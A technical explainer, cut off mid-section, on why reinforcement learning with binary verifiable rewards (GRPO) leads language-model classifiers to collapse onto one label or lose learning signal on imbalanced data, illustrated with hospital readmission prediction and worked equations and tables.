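# Why reinforcement learning with only right-or-wrong rewards can fail on imbalanced classification

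## How a language model is trained to classify by reward

Classification means sorting inputs into a fixed set of labels, such as marking an email as spam or not spam. A large language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, can classify an input by reading it and writing a label. To improve the model at a particular task, developers train it further on examples whose correct labels are known. The long-established method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability that the model writes the correct label. In a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own answers, an automatic check compares each answer with the known label, and training makes the answers that passed more likely.

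RLVR can fail on imbalanced data, where one label is far more common than another. Some models end up giving almost every input the same label. Others hardly improve because too few of their answers provide a learning signal.

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open methods for refining language models after their initial training. It used a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for anything else, both for mathematics and for instructions where a program can check whether the model followed them. The same rule suits classification because a program can easily compare two labels. In *Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Document Image Classification with Vision Language Models* (2025), the model receives 1.0 for the right document class and 0.0 for a wrong one, plus a separate reward for putting the label between tags so that a program can find it. In *Scaling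 Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Lu and colleagues at Meta trained models to decide whether a piece of content breaks a policy. Their models trained by reinforcement learning alone on a few hundred examples often matched or beat SFT models trained on tens of thousands, although their full method also rewarded things other than the label, such as the quality of the reasoning.

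### One training step

Our running example is hospital readmission. When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge note, and the task is to predict from the note whether the patient will be back within 30 days. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, built a language model for this task, NYUTron, from the records of a New York hospital system, using labelled examples and no rewards. The patient in our example came back within 30 days, so the correct label for the note is "yes".

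*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) describes the steps that the common RLVR algorithms share: draw a batch of inputs, have the model write several responses to each, score every response, and update the model. A complete response is called a rollout, and in this task it consists of reasoning followed by a final label. The model picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so rollouts on the same note differ. One may focus on a heart condition that was still unstable at discharge and answer "yes", while another focuses on normal blood tests and answers "no".

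The reward depends only on the final label, not on the reasoning before it, which makes it an outcome reward. Rollout $i$ earns $r_i = 1$ if it ends in "yes" and $r_i = 0$ if it ends in "no". Liu and colleagues found that rewarding only label matches shrank the model's explanations during training from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, followed by a bare true or false.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Liu and colleagues and many others use, turns these rewards into advantages. A rollout's advantage says how strongly, and in which direction, training changes its probability. GRPO draws a group of $G$ rollouts on the same input, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

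$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If $G = 8$ and two of the eight rollouts end in "yes", the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each "yes" rollout has an advantage of about 1.73, and each "no" rollout about −0.58. If all eight had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would have learned nothing from the note.

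More generally, if a share $p$ of the group is correct, each correct rollout gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A correct rollout is therefore reinforced more strongly when fewer others in its group are correct. For groups of 16, *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives an advantage of about 3.87 for a lone correct rollout, against 1 for each correct rollout when eight are correct. The formula depends on how rare correct answers are within the group, not on how common "yes" is across the whole set of notes. According to *TARS* (2026), a paper on visual recognition, this can leave a model biased toward common classes.

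Some developers score a wrong answer −1 instead of 0. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for several classifiers, including one that predicts readmission, in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*. The advantages stay the same, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel the change of scale.

The last part of the step is the update. Leaving out some refinements, it changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

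$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the note, $o_i$ is a rollout, and $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes that rollout after reading the note. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the quantity after it fastest. A positive advantage moves the parameters along this direction and a negative one moves them against it. With rewards of 1 and 0, as Heckel and colleagues show, the sum reduces to the average gradient of the correct rollouts minus the average gradient of the wrong ones, multiplied by a weight that depends on the share correct. In the example, the model becomes slightly more likely to write the two "yes" rollouts and slightly less likely to write the other six. Every token in a rollout shares that rollout's advantage, so a poor argument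 that happened to end in "yes" gets the same encouragement as a sound one.

The refinements limit how much training can change the model. "Clipping" removes the incentive to move a token's probability further from its old value once it has left a narrow range around that value. The original algorithm also penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the one training started from. Liu and colleagues drop this penalty because their models did better without it.

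### A supervised step on the same note

SFT needs no rollouts. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compare the two methods on labelling tasks, and their SFT step minimises the cross-entropy loss on the correct label:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(\text{yes} \mid x)$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. The loss is calculated directly from the correct label, so training on this note pushes the model toward "yes" until it is certain of that answer. RLVR uses the label only to check answers that the model happened to write. The expected reward on this note is the probability that a rollout ends in "yes".

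A second difference is whether the model reasons before answering. The datasets that Yaldiz and colleagues used contain labels but no worked reasoning, so SFT taught the model to write the label immediately, whereas the GRPO-trained model reasoned first. GRPO was about 3% more accurate on average, which they attributed to the reasoning. However, this comparison changes both the training signal and the presence of reasoning.

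### Scoring a classifier when one label is rare

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 discharge notes belong to patients who were readmitted. A class's base rate is its share of the inputs, so the base rate of readmission is 10%. This is realistic, since Jiang and Hensche (2023), in *Characteristics Of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions, 2016-2020*, report 13.9 readmissions per 100 hospital stays in the United States in 2020, and 8.5 per 100 for stays covered by private insurance. Readmission is the target class, which is the class a detector is meant to find.

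Two models classify the notes. The constant model answers "no" every time. The detector answers "yes" for 200 notes, 60 of them real readmissions and 140 false alarms. It misses the other 40 readmissions and correctly answers "no" for the remaining 760 notes.

| | Constant "no" | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Readmissions found, out of 100 | 0 | 60 |
| False alarms, out of 900 | 0 | 140 |
| Accuracy (equal to average reward) | 0.90 | 0.82 |
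| Recall for readmission | 0 | 0.60 |
| Precision for readmission | undefined | 0.30 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Recall is the share of a class's members that the model labels correctly. The detector's recall is 60/100, or 0.60, for "yes" (readmission) and 760/900, or 0.84, for "no". Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that are correct. The detector's precision for "yes" is 60/200, or 0.30.

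Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall of each class, as in scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score*. The constant model has perfect recall on one class and zero on the other, so it scores 0.50, no better than tossing a coin. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls this measure macro recall and shows that it equals the accuracy a model would have if every class were the same size. For example, with 500 readmissions and 500 other notes, always answering "no" would be right half the time.

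F1 combines precision and recall into one number for each class. Opitz gives a form that is easy to compute:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{correct}}{\text{predicted} + \text{actual}}$$

where "predicted" counts how often the model used the label and "actual" counts how many inputs deserved it. The detector gets 120/300 = 0.40 for readmission and 1520/1700 = 0.89 for "no". Macro-F1 averages these without regard to class size, giving 0.65. The constant model gets 0 and 0.95, which average to 0.47. This form also copes with a label that the model never uses, where precision would require dividing by zero. Some papers use the name macro-F1 for a different calculation, which first averages precision and recall over the classes and then combines the two averages. It gives 0.67 for the detector, so the discrepancy here is small, but Opitz cites a proof that the two versions can differ by as much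 as 0.5.

The constant model is useless to a hospital that wants to arrange extra care for patients at risk, yet it earns an average reward of 0.90, while the detector earns 0.82. Each correct label earns a reward of 1, so the average reward over the notes is the accuracy. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not change this ranking. Heckel and colleagues explain that, with rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO in effect maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the probability of a correct answer on a given input. For a model that always answers the same input in the same way, this quantity is either $\pi$ or 0, so its average is accuracy multiplied by $\pi$. A perfect model would beat both, and whether always answering "no" is the best available policy depends on how much information the notes contain.

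Even a good detector can earn less than a model that predicts "no readmission" for every note. Jiang and colleagues tested NYUTron against six physicians on 20 discharge summaries. The median physician caught 50% of the readmissions with a false-alarm rate of 11%, and NYUTron caught 82% at the same false-alarm rate. At those rates, the physician would classify about 850 of the 1,000 notes correctly and NYUTron about 882, so both would earn less than the model that always predicts "no readmission". Twenty cases are far too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the arithmetic gives an idea of how good a detector has to be at this base rate to beat that model on accuracy.

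Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to find design faults in web pages. A typical page has one to three faults among 10 to 18 things to check. They rewarded the model for its F1 score on the faults because accuracy "would reward predicting 'clean' everywhere".

The two models also differ in their decision boundary, the dividing line between inputs that get one label and inputs that get another. If the notes are ranked by how strongly each model links them to readmission, the detector's boundary leaves 200 notes on the "yes" side and the constant model's leaves none. When a classifier outputs a numerical score, its users can move the boundary after training, and Jiang and colleagues chose NYUTron's this way, using validation data. RLVR makes this harder. Liu and colleagues found that once the model has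 written its reasoning, the probability of the label token tends to be near 0 or 1, because the reasoning usually already indicates the conclusion. Yaldiz and colleagues also found that GRPO left nearly all of a model's confidence scores close to 1. Averaging many sampled rollouts, as Liu and colleagues did, recovers a more graded score but takes many times the computation. A user who wants one quick answer per note therefore mostly has to accept the boundary that training produced.

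### Two failures

Class collapse occurs when a trained model gives nearly all inputs the same label. A model can collapse onto the target class, flagging nearly every input, as well as onto the more familiar majority class. Zhou and colleagues observed collapse onto the majority class with real discharge notes. In their data, 22% of patients were readmitted, but one version of their GRPO-trained classifier predicted readmission for only 6%.

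The other failure, weak signal, occurs when training stalls because too few groups contain both right and wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues also trained a model to predict from peer reviews whether a conference had accepted a paper. At the start of reinforcement learning, they drew eight rollouts per training example. All eight were right for 69.5% of the examples and all eight were wrong for 8.6%. Only the remaining 21.9% had nonzero advantages.

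The two failures can occur separately or together. In the peer-review data, the rarer label made up 37% of cases and the model used both labels competently, yet most groups carried no signal. The readmission classifier collapsed even though its training run filtered out groups with identical rewards, so a shortage of signal was not its main problem. Both failures occur when a model answers "no" in every rollout on every note. The model has collapsed, and because all the rollouts on any one note earn the same reward, GRPO has no signal to change its behavior.

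## Mathematical analysis: why training can settle on one label

A classifier can end up giving nearly every input the same label for two reasons. Sometimes the reward makes this the best policy, so the reward has to change, and a better search method would only reach the same policy sooner. At other times a better policy exists but training does not reach it, and changing the reward may not fix that. Developers therefore need to know which problem they have before choosing a fix.

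### When one label earns the most reward

Suppose that a correct "yes" pays $a$, a correct "no" pays $b$, and an error pays nothing. The posterior $\eta$ is the probability that the patient will be readmitted, given the evidence in the discharge note. On average, answering "yes" earns $a\eta$ and answering "no" earns $b(1-\eta)$, so "yes" is the better answer when

$$\eta > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two payoffs and is 0.5 when they are equal.

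We can see what the threshold does by splitting the 1,000 notes into 800 low-risk notes with a posterior of 0.05 and 200 higher-risk notes with a posterior of 0.30. The low-risk notes contain 40 readmissions and the higher-risk notes 60, for the same total of 100 as before. The detector from the running example is the policy that answers "yes" to the 200 higher-risk notes. The table gives each policy's total reward.

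| Payoffs | Threshold | Always "no" | "Yes" to the 200 | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1$, $b=1$ | 0.5 | **900** | 820 | 100 |
| $a=9$, $b=1$ | 0.1 | 900 | **1,300** | 900 |
| $a=30$, $b=1$ | 0.032 | 900 | 2,560 | **3,000** |

With equal rewards, both posteriors lie below the threshold, and no policy using this evidence can earn a higher expected reward than answering "no" for every note. Making the reward for a correct "yes" nine times as large puts the threshold between the two posteriors, so following the detector earns the most. Making it thirty times as large puts the threshold below even the low-risk posterior, so answering "yes" for every note earns the most. The evidence is the same in all three rows, so a model could collapse onto either class by maximising the reward its developers chose.

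This is a standard result about decisions with unequal costs. *Of Dice and Games* (2024) credits Elkan (2001) with showing that the best possible classifier is a threshold on the posterior. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold as $C_{FP}/(C_{FP}+C_{FN})$, where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. A false alarm forfeits $b$ and a miss forfeits $a$, so the two formulas agree. *To do or not to do* (2021) adds that applying such a threshold requires calibrated probabilities. For example, about 30% of the notes given a probability of 0.30 should precede a readmission. A score that only ranks the notes is not enough. A model trained by RLVR need not calculate a posterior, but a developer choosing $a$ and $b$ needs to know roughly where the posteriors lie to tell which row of the table applies.

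Changing the mix of training notes also moves the boundary. If a developer draws readmissions and other notes in equal numbers, the odds of readmission rise ninefold in both groups. The posterior probability of readmission rises from 0.05 to 0.32 for the low-risk notes and from 0.30 to 0.79 for the higher-risk notes. Equal payoffs now favour "yes" for the higher-risk notes only, just as $a=9$ did on the original mix. Standard GRPO's normalisation cancels a payoff that depends only on the correct label, so resampling and changing the payoffs are not interchangeable there.

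A constant answer is optimal only when every posterior lies on the same side of the threshold, so rarity alone does not make it optimal. If some notes had a posterior of 0.9 and the rewards were the same for both labels, a model would earn more by answering "yes" to those notes, however rare they were. Readmission is a hard case because discharge notes seldom provide such strong evidence, so the collapse that Zhou and colleagues observed on readmission data may be partly due to the reward itself.

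In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a closely related comparison of payoffs. In one task, a model judged whether a short Python program was correct. The verdict "correct" always paid $b$, even for a faulty program. The verdict "buggy" paid $r$, but only if the model also supplied an input on which the program failed, which it managed with probability $p$. On a faulty program, looking for the bug is the better choice when $pr > b$. They repeated the comparison with logic problems, and with school mathematics where the model could answer "I don't know". No run in which $pr$ exceeded $b$, using the value of $p$ before training, collapsed onto the answer that paid without a check.

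Runs well below that line collapsed, but some just below it recovered because practice raised the model's success rate before it had stopped making attempts. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for improvement, and all nine lottery runs below the line collapsed. Training on discharge notes could recover in the same way. The relevant posterior depends on what the model can extract from a note, so a policy that is optimal early in training can stop being optimal once the model reads better, provided it still sometimes answers "yes".

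### A policy with one bias and one feature

A very simple policy shows how training can go wrong even when the reward is sound. The derivation is only an illustration, since a real language model has a vast number of parameters and usually reasons before it answers. Let the policy answer "yes" to note $x$ with probability

$$s(x) = \sigma\big(\beta + w f(x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

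where $f(x)$ is a feature of the note, such as a mention of an unstable heart condition, and $w$ is the weight that the policy gives it. The bias $\beta$ affects every note alike. At the start $w=0$, so the policy ignores the feature and answers "yes" with the same probability $s$ everywhere. If the base rate of readmission is $q$ and each correct label pays 1, the expected reward is

$$J = qs + (1-q)(1-s),$$

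and its gradient with respect to the bias is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \beta} = (2q-1)\,s(1-s).$$

When $q$ is below 0.5, this is negative for every $s$ between 0 and 1, including when $s$ equals the base rate. As long as the model does not use the feature, training keeps lowering the bias and "yes" becomes rarer and rarer.

The gradient on the feature's weight is $s(1-s)$ times the average of $(2y-1)f(x)$, where $y$ is 1 for a readmission and 0 otherwise. The same factor $s(1-s)$ shrinks this gradient toward 0 as $s$ approaches 0, so the policy also loses the signal it could use to learn the feature.

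By contrast, a supervised training step that reduces the cross-entropy loss moves the bias in proportion to $q-s$ and the weight in proportion to the average of $(y-s)f(x)$. The bias update is zero when $s=q$ and changes sign if $s$ falls below $q$.

The next table compares the two methods at a base rate of 0.1, using a perfect feature that equals 1 for every readmission and 0 for every other note. The GRPO columns assume very large groups.

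| $s$ | Bias: expected reward | Bias: GRPO | Bias: cross-entropy | Weight: expected reward | Weight: GRPO | Weight: cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.200 | −0.400 | −0.400 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | −0.072 | −0.240 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.030 | 0.090 |
| 0.01 | −0.008 | −0.080 | +0.090 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.099 |

At $s=0.01$, cross-entropy pushes the weight 100 times as hard as expected reward does. In general the ratio is $1/s$, because cross-entropy raises the logarithm of the probability of the correct label, whereas expected reward raises the probability itself. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same factor for any task with rewards of 1 and 0, with the probability of success in place of $s$. Another way to see the difference comes from Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, who expand the log-probability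 of success $p$ as

$$\log p = -(1-p) - \frac{(1-p)^2}{2} - \frac{(1-p)^3}{3} - \cdots$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only the first term. The later terms are small when $p$ is near 1, but they matter when success is rare.

Cross-entropy would train the policy to match the rate of "yes" in each group, which is 0.05 for the 800 low-risk notes and 0.30 for the 200 higher-risk notes. A user who always took the likelier label would still get "no" for all 1,000 notes. But the higher-risk notes would still rank above the others, so the user could recover the detector by lowering the cutoff to 0.1. Keeping that distinction does not increase expected reward when the payoffs are equal. If $f$ marks the 200 higher-risk notes, the gradient on its weight is $-0.08\,s(1-s)$, which is negative because "no" is usually right even for those notes.

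### What GRPO's normalisation changes

GRPO divides by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. In a large group on one note, $\sigma$ is close to $\sqrt{s(1-s)}$ whichever label is correct, so the division turns the factor $s(1-s)$ into its square root. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) obtain the same kind of factor in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, $p(1-p)/\sigma$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers in a group. Since $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for rewards of 1 and 0, their factor is also a square root. The signal therefore fades more slowly, but the bias gradient still points toward "no".

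The square root also depends on large groups. At $s=0.01$, about 92% of groups of eight contain no "yes", and the average push is only about a quarter of the value in the table. The lone correct "yes" that GRPO reinforces strongly may also be a lucky guess. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* distinguishes success through reasoning from success without it, and GRPO amplifies both equally. With only two labels, a guess has a good chance of being right. Reinforcing a guessed "yes" would raise the bias without teaching the policy which notes should get that answer.

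### When the evidence separates the classes

If the notes revealed for certain which patients would return, every posterior would be 0 or 1. With equal payoffs, the correct label would then have the higher expected reward on every note, and the most accurate policy would have exactly the right boundary. If a model still collapsed to one label, the cause would be a failure to optimise the reward rather than the threshold.

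The simple policy with its perfect feature is such a case. With exact gradients of the expected reward and small steps, it eventually learns the boundary, but it first moves a long way in the wrong direction. In a numerical solution of its equations starting from $s=0.5$, the probability of "yes" on readmission notes falls to about 1.3% before it begins to rise, because the 900 other notes lower the shared bias faster than the 100 readmission notes increase the weight. With GRPO's normalisation, in the large-group limit, the probability falls below 0.04% because the square root makes the other notes keep lowering the bias for longer.

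A real training run might not get out of this dip. At a probability of 1.3%, only about one in ten groups of eight answers contains a "yes", so the model learns nothing from most readmission notes at any given step. If the developer stops training there, or if "yes" answers are too rare to outweigh the noise, the resulting model looks just like one that settled on "no" because "no" was the best answer.

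How far the policy shifts toward "no" depends on how strongly the feature affects the answer. If the feature equals 3 instead of 1 on readmission notes, its influence grows nine times as fast, and the probability of "yes" on those notes rises from the first step. Every note can change the bias, but only some can change the feature's influence, so the outcome depends on which changes faster. A model that already connects the relevant evidence to the answer before reinforcement learning begins has an advantage.

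*Ray Interference* (2019) describes similar plateaus in a small problem where one policy learns two tasks with shared parameters. In one set of experiments, 20% of runs crossed a very flat plateau. The plateaus disappeared when the policy learned from cross-entropy, when it chose its actions uniformly at random during training, or when each task had separate parameters. So the plateaus required both that the tasks interfere with each other and that the policy learn only from actions it already tended to take. A language model trained by RLVR on one large set of notes meets both conditions.

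### Does expected reward make collapse inevitable?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that maximising expected reward makes a policy concentrate on a few outcomes even when exploration is perfect. They consider a policy that chooses directly among outcomes. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its reward minus the average reward, they prove that exact gradient ascent changes the relative odds of two outcomes at the rate

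$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

The training update multiplies each outcome's advantage by that outcome's probability. If two outcomes are equally good, the more common one therefore gets the larger update, and the gap between them widens. In one experiment, a policy moved on a grid toward two goals with equal rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy found both goals early in training with GRPO, but eventually nearly 100% of its attempts went to the goal with more paths.

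The theorem's setting has several good outcomes for the same task, whereas a discharge note has one correct label. On a single readmission note, "yes" has an advantage of $1-s$ and "no" has $-s$, so the formula gives a rate of $2s(1-s)$ in favour of "yes", which is positive whenever $0<s<1$. The theorem therefore implies that a policy trained on that note alone would move toward the correct label, though about 25 times more slowly at $s=0.01$ than at $s=0.5$.

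If the policy ignores the notes and treats "yes" and "no" as two outcomes for the whole dataset, their average rewards are $q$ and $1-q$. The formula then gives $2(2q-1)s(1-s)$, which is the bias gradient from the simple policy, doubled because this version has a separate parameter for each label. Here the policy collapses onto the majority class because "no" has the higher average reward, not because of a feedback loop between equally good answers.

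The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose does not work here either. They divide an outcome's reward by how often that outcome appears in its group, which raised the share of valid solutions that a language model found on a causal reasoning benchmark from 16% to 44%. But when a note has one correct label, all the correct rollouts in a group have the same outcome and so receive the same multiplier. GRPO then cancels this multiplier by dividing by the standard deviation, leaving the update unchanged.

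The theorem applies more directly when a program accepts several labels for the same input. Fan and colleagues trained a small label classifier on descriptions of Persian cats and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian". In every variant they tried, the classifier ended up using only one label. Early sampling noise determined which one, and larger groups delayed the outcome without preventing it. A classifier could also drop a correct label when categories overlap in a real labelling scheme, but an ordinary yes-or-no task has only one correct label per input.

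Sinha and colleagues also state that their equation holds with or without a penalty for drifting from a reference model, as long as the objective remains expected reward. But such a penalty changes the objective. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the known result that, at the optimum of the penalised objective, equally rewarded answers keep the relative odds they had in the reference model.

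### How one note changes the answer to another

Training on a single readmission note favours "yes", so collapse in a separable task must come from the way notes affect one another through shared parameters. Li and colleagues studied this in a model small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model solved 64 single-digit multiplication problems, and the checking program accepted one designated wrong answer to each problem as well as the correct one. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the total number of accepted wrong answers constant.

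With GRPO and groups of eight, the average share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell by about 0.10 during training when each accepted error was specific to one problem, but rose by about 0.66 when the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64 problems. In a separate comparison without sampling, the effect of sharing a wrong answer disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network.

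They explain this by adding up the effects of different problems on an answer's probability. Problems that accept the answer raise its probability, and problems that reject it lower it. In the simplest case, where an update affects all problems alike and the model gives the answer equally often on each, the answer's probability rises if the share of problems that accept it exceeds the model's current pass rate. For the discharge notes, "no" is correct on 90% of inputs, while a policy that ignores the feature has a pass rate of $0.9-0.8s$, which is below 0.9 whenever $s$ is above 0, so "no" keeps gaining probability. Multiplying the difference, $0.8s$, by the probability of "no" gives $0.8s(1-s)$, which equals the strength of the bias gradient.

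This match concerns only the mechanism, and the multiplication experiment does not show how often real classifiers collapse. The widely accepted answer in that experiment was wrong, whereas "no" is correct for most notes. The formula also assumes that correct answers to different problems do not reinforce one another, but two readmission notes share the correct answer "yes". Whether the wrong answer ended above or below its starting level depended on the learning rate, and other effects in the network were about as large as the one in the formula.

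In the theory Ding (2026) presents in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, a parameter belonging to one problem receives only $1/N$ of the training signal from $N$ problems, while a shared bias receives all of it. Ding tested the role of a shared direction by removing it from a small network that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. The ordinary network often ended up giving every input the same answer. A version whose structure cancelled any push common to all inputs never did, but adding an output bias made it collapse to one answer again.

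However, Ding rewarded agreement with the network's own majority vote, without using correct labels. That reward can amplify an accidental preference for either answer. With known labels and equally common classes, $2q-1$ is zero, so the simple policy has no such push at the start. The study still shows that forcing a model to use both labels equally often can fail. An extra reward for balanced answers stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers came to follow a pattern unrelated to the task.

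Similar classes can interfere with each other even without a bias that covers all inputs. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues trained their cat classifier only on Persians and tested it on Siamese cats. The probability of the correct Siamese label fell, and it fell faster when the descriptions of the two breeds were more alike. Larger groups had delayed collapse on the Persians, but they made this drop worse. Because a class with no training examples is the extreme case of a rare class, the experiment suggests that a rare class is most at risk when it resembles a common one.

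Bottman and Oblomkov measured this interference in language models. Their "coupling" is how much an update on one class moves the verdict on the other class, divided by how much it moves the verdict on its own class. One model trained on logic problems had a coupling of 1.03 before reinforcement learning, so an update moved its verdict on every problem almost equally. Applied to the notes with equal payoffs and $q=0.1$, their equation implies that the probability of "yes" on readmission notes falls at first if the coupling exceeds $1/9$, because nine times as many notes produce updates that lower it. The simple policy has a coupling of 0.5 when its feature equals 1 and 0.1 when it equals 3, which is why only the weaker feature produced a dip.

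The same dip appeared in their experiments, although the code task was balanced, with half of its programs faulty. A code model trained with payoffs only slightly in favour of finding bugs recognised just 26% of faulty programs after ten steps. When trained on faulty programs alone, it recognised 92%. But it then had no correct programs to learn from, and by step 30 it had collapsed onto the "faulty" label. It called none of the correct programs correct, down from 80% before reinforcement learning.

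Excessive rewards did similar damage. With $pr$ at three times $b$, the share of correct programs that two code models called correct fell to 13% and 30% within 40 steps and had recovered only to 45% and 52% by step 100. The threshold formula cannot explain this drop. Calling a correct program buggy never earned a reward, because no input could expose a bug that did not exist, so the best policy still called those programs correct. The strong incentive to find bugs in faulty programs had spilled over to correct ones. A large reward for the target class can therefore cause false alarms in two ways, by lowering the threshold and by changing the model's answers on notes that should have kept the other label.

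In some of the collapsed models, training had moved the answers across the boundary between the classes, but the models still held the information they had stopped using. Before training on the logic problems, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activations to tell the two kinds of problem apart, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed versions of that model. Given a random problem of each kind, the classifier still ranked the pair correctly 92–99% of the time, but with its original cutoff it misclassified 55–98% of the problems from the class at stake.

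## Mathematical analysis: why hard cases give little signal

A classifier can stop improving on its hardest inputs even if it uses both labels competently and the rewards put the decision threshold in the right place. GRPO learns from an input only when some rollouts are right and others are wrong, but on many hard inputs the model makes the same mistake in every rollout.

### The chance that a group carries a signal

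Let $p$ be the probability that one rollout on a given input ends in the correct label. If the $G$ rollouts in a group are independent, they are all correct with probability $p^G$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. Both outcomes produce a zero-variance group. The chance of a mixed group, which contains at least one right and one wrong answer, is therefore

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to study the choice of group size. The table gives the formula's value for three group sizes.

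| Chance of a correct rollout | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.062 |

The formula gives the same value for $p=0.98$ as for $p=0.02$. Losing the signal at 0.98 does little harm, because the model already answers correctly almost always. At 0.02, the model still has most of the task to learn, but 85% of its groups of eight provide no learning signal.

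A model's overall accuracy does not determine how many groups are mixed. At 50% accuracy, nearly every group of eight is mixed if $p$ is 0.5 on every input, but no group is mixed if the model is always right on half the inputs and always wrong on the other half. In the peer-review data of Zhou and colleagues, all eight rollouts were wrong for 8.6% of the examples. Coin tosses would produce that result only 0.4% of the time, so the model was consistently wrong on most of these examples.

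### Confident errors near the boundary

Rollouts on an input near the decision boundary can all give the same answer, even though the evidence in the input points both ways, because they vary only as much as the model's sampling does. If a model habitually treats a slightly abnormal blood test as harmless, all eight rollouts on a note can end in "no", even if a small change to the model's parameters would reverse the answer.

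In the simple policy with one bias and one feature, the log-odds of answering "yes" are $z=\beta+wf(x)$, and the boundary lies at $z=0$. A group of eight is more likely than not to be mixed only if $p$ is between 0.083 and 0.917, that is, if $z$ is between −2.4 and 2.4. If training doubles both $\beta$ and $w$, the boundary stays where it was, but every note's log-odds double. Only notes whose log-odds were between −1.2 and 1.2 before the doubling still give mixed groups more often than not, so a readmission note just on the wrong side of the boundary can stop contributing.

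GRPO tends to sharpen a model's answers in this way. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* found that GRPO pushed success rates on individual mathematics problems toward 0 or 1.

Larger groups widen the useful range slowly. With 64 rollouts, the range extends to log-odds of ±4.5, so eight times the computation less than doubles it. When success is rare, the chance of a mixed group is roughly $Gp$, and doubling the group size at most doubles that chance. A 95% chance of a mixed group requires 149 rollouts at $p=0.02$ and about 3,000 at $p=0.001$.

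### Information in a label and in a failed answer

Suppose a help desk sorts messages into 50 categories, all equally likely for a new message. The correct label carries $\log_2 50\approx 5.6$ bits of information. A wrong guess rules out one category, which gives only 0.03 bits. A correct guess gives the full 5.6 bits but has a 1 in 50 chance of happening, so checking one guess gives 0.14 bits on average, a fortieth of what the label provides.

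A failure carries little information, and GRPO uses it only if another rollout in the group succeeds. If all eight rollouts in a group name wrong categories, every advantage is zero and the model remains just as likely to name those categories again. When the model correctly names a tail class in 2% of rollouts, 85% of that class's groups of eight therefore produce no update, whereas SFT raises the probability of the right label at every step.

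With two labels, a wrong answer reveals the right one, so the reward contains as much information as the label. GRPO still discards this information when all eight rollouts incorrectly output "no", which is when the model most needs correcting. Having only two labels also creates a different problem, because a model can often be right without understanding the input.

### Correct answers from guessing

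*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* divides a model's successes into two kinds. Let $p_r$ be the probability that the model reaches the correct answer through reasoning, and $p_g$ the probability that it gets the answer in some other way when reasoning has not produced it. The total chance of success is

$$p=p_r+(1-p_r)\,p_g.$$

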